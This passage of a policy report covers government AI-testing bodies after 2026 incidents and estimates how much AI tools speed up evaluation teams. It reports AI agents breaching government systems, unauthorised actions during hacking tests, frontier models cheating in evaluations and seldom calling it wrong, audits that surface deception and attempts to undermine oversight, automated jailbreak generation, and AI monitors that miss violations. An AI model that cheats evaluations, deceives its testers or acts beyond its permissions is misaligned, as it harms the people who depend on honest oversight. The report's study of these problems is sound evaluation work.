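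The Force's membership could matter more than its stated task. *The Super Intelligence Force* (Brooks 2026) lists its leaders as Jay Clayton (director of national intelligence), Andrew Ferguson (Federal Trade Commission), Emil Michael (Pentagon) and Scott Kupor (Office of Personnel Management). Kupor's office can approve faster federal hiring, and Ferguson's commission can demand documents from companies. A president who wanted to expand state AI capacity quickly would need people like them. But according to ABC News, by November the White House had announced only that the Force formally existed and that Trump's science advisers would write a report on AI risks.

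### Britain from the October Budget to the welfare department attack

The British government announced the extra £120 million for AISI a few days before the Budget of 28 October. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the summer's incidents had by then put governments under pressure to act. The award probably raises AISI's expected budget by about two-thirds, but a surge in staff will take until well into 2027.

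The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, came a month later. Staff detected it on the night of Thursday 26 November and took several services offline. The next morning, the department announced in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026) that payments would continue as normal. On Saturday it confirmed a deliberate attack but found no evidence that anyone's personal details had leaked, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026).

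Burnham responded on Monday, four days after the detection. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his main commitments:

- a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair
- an urgent investigation of the attack, an expert review of its lessons and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences
- an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, committing ministers to review whether its rules should cover government services
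- a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, for agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

The compact would have four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The second and third would give testers some of what they now lack, but a G20 agreement would probably not be binding, and the leaders' summit is in November 2027. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long.

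The Cabinet committee could have an effect sooner. AISI can already brief the prime minister, but through the committee its findings also reach the ministers who control budgets and legislation. The committee was new in early December, so it had no record to judge.

It is also hard to know how much of this the attack caused. AISI's directors sent Burnham their warning about human control on 29 November, and their evidence went back months. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before. The attack explains the reviews of cyber defences, but the compact and the committee probably resulted more from AISI's advice. If so, the institute influenced the response because it already existed and the prime minister listened to it.

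### Australia after the Medicare breach

Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach on 24 September and said that no personal information was believed to have leaked, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Two days later, Pearlman's *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) described him calling for global safeguards even though the breach had also exposed gaps in Australia's own cyber defences.

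By about 10 November his government was planning a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This was a change from the national AI plan of December 2025, which had relied mainly on existing laws. A minor breach was enough to cause it, which supports the surge argument's third premise. But the planned regulator still needs a law, a budget and staff.

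### How long each response took

The table counts days from each event. Several exact dates are missing, so it counts the summer hacks from mid-July and the Medicare breach from mid-June, and those counts could be off by about two weeks. The figures for British money and staff are projections.

| Event | Official attention | Promise | New legal authority | Money available | New staff working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
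| Mythos, US | a few days | 28 | none over developers | none for CAISI by day 215 | none |
| Summer hacks, US | by day 75 | 75 | none | none for CAISI by day 115 | none |
| Summer hacks, UK | by day 100 | 100 | none | about 260 | about 500 |
| Welfare department attack, UK | 1 | 4 | none by day 9 | none beyond the October Budget | none |
| Medicare breach, Australia | about 100 | about 150 | none | none announced | none |

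Promises came faster as the year went on, from 75 or 100 days after the summer hacks to four days after the welfare department attack. One reason may be that the attack directly hit a government service. The later steps did not get faster. By early December, none of the five cases had led to new power over developers, and only one had led to new money for a testing body.

Existing staff respond much faster than new ones. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after the announcement because its testers were already on staff and Anthropic had given them access. Evaluators hired with the October money will take about 16 months to produce useful work.

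### Why money followed in Britain and not in the US

Timing helped Britain because the autumn Budget came about 104 days after the Hugging Face breach, when the incidents were still in the news. A government with a majority can also expect Parliament to pass its Budget. American agencies were operating on stopgap funding, which made a quick increase harder.

But the US administration could have avoided procedural delays by using the Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund. IFP points to this fund, which typically has tens of millions of dollars a year for one-off investments or surge capacity. There is no public sign that the department used it for CAISI. The administration could have found enough money for a larger centre within weeks, so the lack of an increase looks more like a choice than the result of a delay.

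AISI was also an easier body to fund than CAISI, which had lost two directors and mostly stopped publishing. In Kingdon's terms, the US had the problem and a policy proposal, IFP's costed plan for an $84 million centre, but it lacked favourable political conditions. Trump also faced conflicting pressures. Voters were worried about AI before the midterm elections, while AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with him.

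Two countries are too few to establish whether an incident would trigger rapid growth, and Britain might have raised AISI's budget without one, though the earlier plan for a flat budget makes that less likely. The comparison does suggest that an incident speeds up growth mainly where a government already values its testing body. Even a successful surge can be small. With the award, AISI would still have far fewer staff than continuous supervision requires.

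### How a surge can misfire

Governments may respond to an incident by releasing less information, as when officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports weeks after Mythos. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Congress would have to fund rapid growth, and secrecy gives its members less reason to do so.

Another risk is that governments prepare for a repeat of the last attack instead of expanding their capacity to test models. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That should help hospitals and power companies, but it wouldn't give AISI the right to inspect a model. Burnham's office says the Budget allocated £500 million to frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's £120 million is less than a quarter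 of that sum. In the US, Trump also signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" on the day of the September accord, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and renaming documents leaves officials less time for testing.

A surge can also take staff away from existing work. Burnham has asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and has offered its expertise to other countries and to AI companies. He announced no extra money for this. Suppose 20 of AISI's 100 technical staff spend 13 weeks on these tasks. Those 260 person-weeks would be enough for three or four model tests, using the earlier light estimate of 12 people for six weeks per test. The new work may be worth it, but AISI would do less testing while ministers were most worried.

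Interest eventually fades after an incident. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public becomes alarmed, learns how costly a solution would be and gradually moves on. Pandemic preparedness followed this course. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion on it, but Congress never provided most of the money. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how fast AI had risen as an issue since July, but the issue could lose that prominence before the 2027 spending review, when the government decides whether AISI keeps its larger budget.

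### Preparing before the next incident

A government can cut these delays by making decisions in advance. A reserve fund would save the most time in the US, where money arrived more than a year later through the normal budget calendar than through the emergency one. At the earlier cost of $454,000 per employee, about $9 million would pay for 20 more evaluators for a year. Congress could also specify which incidents would release the money, such as an AI agent breaking into a government system, so officials wouldn't have to argue about whether an incident counts. Any such list will miss some incidents, so the commerce secretary would need some discretion too. One-off money can't pay permanent salaries, so the reserve would only cover costs until the next budget.

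Money alone won't shorten training or security clearance, but the government could shorten both by vetting standby experts in advance and giving them practice on its tests. Each year, paying 60 people from universities, non-profits and other agencies for two weeks of exercises would cost a little over $1 million at the same rate. If the government called up 20 of them, it would have a first evaluation in about two months, after a week to arrange the call-up, a week of refresher training and six weeks of testing. The emergency calendar for new recruits takes six months. The government would have to leave out people who work for the developer under investigation, and the experts' employers might need them in the same crisis.

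Ministers can also have a bill ready. Britain's Coronavirus Act became law in March 2020, six days after its introduction, partly because officials had already drafted legislation for a flu pandemic. A similar bill for AI could require a developer to hand over a model and its logs after a serious incident, and let ministers suspend the model's use while evaluators examine it. Parliament gets little time to review emergency laws, so it would be better to publish the draft beforehand and make the powers expire, as most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers did after two years.

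Finally, officials need to practise. With a written plan, American agencies could have known in April who should get access to Mythos first and who should call the banks. The US and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it will be of little use unless people on both sides know when to use it and what they may disclose.

Exercises also have to lead to changes. In 2016 British officials rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans couldn't cope with a severe one. When Covid arrived just over three years later, the government still hadn't acted on many of the lessons.

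## How much AI tools multiply a small evaluation team

A testing body can use AI to do more work without waiting to hire more people. Within a year, a good team using AI could probably do about 1.5 times as much work as it could without AI, and within three years about 2.4 times as much. AI already writes test scenarios and reads results quickly. People still have to decide what to test, judge what the results mean and take responsibility for the report, and those steps limit the total gain.

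An evaluation has seven steps. Evaluators design the test, build the tasks and the computer systems that run them, and run the model. They then work on elicitation, read the transcripts (records of everything the model wrote and did), interpret the results, and report them.

### Designing and building tests

People still do most of the design, at least for tests of weapons knowledge. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, is the first benchmark from a partnership between CAISI and Scale AI. Experts curated the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A test of this kind needs people who know which answers would help someone poison others. DualChem appeared 20 months after the partners announced their agreement, though they didn't spend all that time writing questions.

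Much of the work saved in building evaluations comes from ordinary software. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free framework for setting up, scoring and logging multi-step tests. More than 200 ready-made evaluations now run on it. AISI reports that Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had features Apollo would have needed months to build. A new institute can skip that engineering too, but AISI has already had this benefit for two years.

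AI now also writes some of the tests. Anthropic says evaluations take a long time to develop and can soon become obsolete, because new models train on them or become too capable for them. With Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short instruction. An "auditor" model turns it into a scenario, plays the user and simulates the software tools, and a "judge" model scores the transcript. The announcement, *Petri*, describes a trial of 111 instructions on 14 frontier models, which brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios three months later. Anthropic says AISI has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, according to IT Brief Australia.

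Petri explores widely, while *Bloom* measures how often and how severely one chosen behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used it to test 16 models for four behaviours and found that its scores correlated strongly with their own hand labels.

Invented scenarios can look so artificial that a model realizes it is being tested. To avoid this, Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had the auditor continue from the opening of a real coding session. Across 900 audits, the models mentioned being tested no more often than models did in the real sessions. An AI judge also couldn't reliably tell 90 of the continuations from the originals, though this could be because the judge is bad at spotting fakes.

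This method suits tests of behaviour. A hacking test needs real software with a real flaw, so simulated tools are much less useful there, and people still have to check that the system works as intended.

### Running tests and eliciting abilities

Software already runs most tests, and it can now determine when to stop them. Evaluators usually fix the number of attempts in advance, which wastes runs on tasks where the answer is already clear. AISI's tool optstop instead ends a test once the estimate is precise enough or has settled. In AISI's *Optimal stopping*, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. However, AISI tried it on public benchmarks, and the tool is designed to collect more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time. Savings will probably be smaller on the most dangerous tasks, where one rare success may be the most important result.

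Tests also need watching while they run. AISI says the unauthorised actions during its hacking tests in July began on the 25th. Its security monitoring raised the alarm on the morning of the 28th.

Elicitation is only partly automated. In February 2026 AISI published an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Measuring what a model can do takes more human attention, because low scores have many causes. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks. One model refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's misuse filter in 30%. Someone who saw only the scores would have mistaken these failures for a lack of ability.

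*ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing AI auditors either refuse to play a malicious user or fail to get harmful work out of the model they are testing, which makes that model look safer than it is.

### Reading transcripts

In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe one test in which an AI agent tried to produce a machine-learning paper, handing parts of the work to 79 helper agents. Together they generated about 13 million tokens, or roughly 10 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 16 weeks to read it all. No testing body would pay for that, so AI review mostly allows checks that otherwise wouldn't happen.

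According to NIST, CAISI could not feasibly read every transcript when it searched its past evaluations for cheating, so it used three AI models to score each one against a list of known tricks. Each model gave its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported the cases that averaged at least 5. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* presents such tools as a way for evaluators to scale up their work.

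AISI uses a similar monitor. It found cheating attempts in 7.8% of runs by Mythos Preview and 14.1% of those by GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats these rates as minimums because the monitor can miss cases. People also review transcripts for every capability result AISI publishes, which slows the work down. Asking the models can't replace this review, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

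The best error rates come from Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They built AI scanners for four flaws that can spoil a test and compared the results with human grades. "Caught" below is the share of flawed transcripts the scanner flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of sound transcripts it flagged.

| Flaw in the test | GPT-5.4: caught | GPT-5.4: false alarms | Claude Sonnet 4.6: caught | Claude Sonnet 4.6: false alarms |
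| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer within the model's reach | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are flawed because they contain an answer that the model could look up. At GPT-5.4's rates, the scanner flags 214 transcripts, of which 70 are flawed. A person who checks only those does about a fifth of the reading and misses the other 30 flawed transcripts. The real performance may be worse, because the graders could see the scanners' output, which may have influenced them.

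Other signals are much easier to detect. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, built a scanner for refusals and checked it against 400 samples that a researcher had labelled. It scored 0.998 on F1, a measure that penalises missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect scanner. Mohl and colleagues' scanners scored between 0.14 and 0.74. A refusal is usually visible in the text, but a broken tool counts as a flaw only if the designers didn't intend it, and the scanner often lacks that information.

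People also have to read transcripts to measure these error rates. They need about 100 confirmed cases for a usable estimate of how much a scanner catches. If one transcript in ten contains the flaw the scanner looks for, they have to read about 1,000 to find that many. Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the validation whenever the model behind the scanner changes, and evaluators will want to switch to the newest model every few months.

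### Judging and reporting the results

Expert judgement is the step AI has changed least. In one hacking test, a model broke in using a secret key it seemed to remember from its training. Mohl and colleagues report that neither the scanners nor the human grader could decide whether this was a flaw in the test or fair use of public knowledge. The answer depends on what the test is meant to measure.

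A government may also need to know whether a model is safe enough to release, and automated audits are poorly suited to that question. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports that Petri's developers found its absolute scores unstable, though comparisons between models remain informative, and that an auditor's effectiveness is limited by its own abilities. An evaluator could use Petri to show that a new model deceives more often than the last one, but not to certify that it deceives rarely enough to release.

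For reporting, Transect produces a timeline of a long run and links each label to the passage it is based on. In the machine-learning test, it showed that the agents had spent most of their effort on operations and writing, with little sign of sustained work on hypotheses. An official still has to decide what to tell a minister or a company, and defend that decision.

### The gain for the whole evaluation

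Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the total gain when only part of a job gets faster. If a share p of the work runs s times faster, the whole job runs

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

times faster. If 60% of the work runs ten times faster, that part shrinks to 6% of the original time. The other 40% takes as long as before, so the job takes 46% of the original time and runs about 2.2 times faster.

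| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

If AI does 60% of the work ten times faster, the human steps take up 87% of the new total time. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise the team's overall speed-up only from 2.2 times to 2.5 times, while expanding AI's share of the work to 80% at the same tenfold speed would raise it to 3.6 times. At that speed, the human steps take most of the time until AI handles about 91% of the work.

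Checking what AI produces reduces the gain further. If the checks take a tenth of the original hours, the 2.2 falls to 1.8.

Studies of other work have found the same pattern. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. By Amdahl's law, those figures fit if coding took about 36% of the working time before AI and the rest of the work did not speed up.

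*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. That would let them do about 1.2 times as much work in a 40-hour week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk, and the study concludes that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. Google co-produced the study, and people are poor judges of their own time savings, so the seven hours may be too high. Evaluation consists largely of testing and checking, so the finding about bottlenecks matters more here than the hours saved.

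### Objections to relying on AI tools

AI also speeds up the developers that evaluators have to keep up with. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten common failures, such as deception. The best methods also worked on new tests, including Petri audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. If such tools let developers release models 1.5 times as often, evaluators would have to do 1.5 times as much testing to maintain the same coverage. But they only need to keep up with the number of models and the difficulty of testing each one, not with the developers' research, and they can use tools like Petri for free. They also need private scenarios, because a developer could train its models to pass the public ones.

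Using a company's model to judge that company's models creates a conflict of interest. Dubois and colleagues note that AI graders sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models. AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in a fifth of the transcripts it reviewed. Evaluators can reduce the conflict by using judges from other developers. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) used three Chinese models as judges, but they barely agreed on how realistic the test scenarios were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.14, 0.15 and −0.04 for three behaviours. Realism is a vague criterion, and judges probably agree more on whether a model refused.

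Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 30% of violations independently, all three miss less than 3%, but if they all miss the same ones, the figure stays at 30%. Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement between models doesn't establish that they are right. Evaluators can measure shared errors by planting violations. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does this by having AI edit real transcripts so that they break a chosen rule. People can also read a random sample of the transcripts that no judge flagged, which might catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant.

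AI review adds little to a computing bill that is already rising. At the illustrative price of $2 per million tokens used earlier, three judges could read the 13-million-token transcript for about $78. Sixteen weeks of an evaluator's time would cost around $165,000 at CAISI's estimated cost per employee. Running the model under test is the expensive part, and early stopping reduces that cost.

Officials may also lack approved access to good tools. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, uses only specific models. The State Department's chatbot saves its staff an estimated two hours a week, only 5% of a normal working week. An Agriculture Department official said his agency no longer had the resources to keep a person checking AI's work. AISI and CAISI are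 better placed, since both already use AI reviewers. For classified tests, an agency could run an open-weight model on its own servers as the judge, but that model would be some months behind the frontier.

### A defensible gain in one year and in three

Estimating the speed-up for the whole job requires knowing what share of the hours each step takes. IFP's staffing plan for CAISI is a rough guide. It assigns about half of the main technical staff to building tests and standards, somewhat over a quarter to running tests and following the field, and a fifth to sharing findings. The finer split and the speed-ups in the table are judgements based on the evidence above, and the speed-ups allow for time spent checking AI's work.

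| Step | Share of hours | Who does it in late 2026 | Speed-up within one year | Speed-up within three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 20% | mostly people | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Building | 30% | AI writes scenarios; people build and check complex systems | 2 | 5 |
| Running | 5% | software, with people on watch | 2 | 5 |
| Elicitation | 10% | people and automated attacks | 1.25 | 2.5 |
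| Reading transcripts | 10% | AI first, then people | 3 | 5 |
| Expert judgement | 5% | people | 1 | 1 |
| Reporting | 20% | mostly people | 1.25 | 2 |
| Whole evaluation | 100% | | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The total gain depends most on how much AI speeds up building and reporting. If AI makes building only 1.5 times faster in the first year and doesn't help with reporting, the total gain is 1.3 times. If it makes building three times faster and reporting 1.5 times faster, the total gain is 1.7 times. Similar changes to the three-year figures give a range of 2 to 3 times.

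At AISI's past rate of staff growth, a 1.5-fold gain in output equals about nine months of hiring, and a 2.4-fold gain about 19 months. AISI already has part of this gain because it uses several of the tools. CAISI's appropriation supports at most 22 people. With the tools, they could do the work of 33 within a year and 53 within three, which is slightly fewer than the 57 in IFP's limited version of the centre. But CAISI can adopt the tools without waiting for a budget round, so they could help within the one-year window even under normal procedures.

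A much larger gain would require evaluators to hand design and judgement to AI as well. AI may soon be able to do this work, since Claude Opus 5.5 already chooses AI experiments more efficiently than human experts in TasteVal. If every step ran ten times faster, the whole evaluation would too. But governments would then rely on AI to certify AI, and AISI's directors have warned that safety techniques remain unproven for much more capable systems. Until those techniques are proven, a government should plan on a twofold or threefold gain, even if the tools could deliver a tenfold one.
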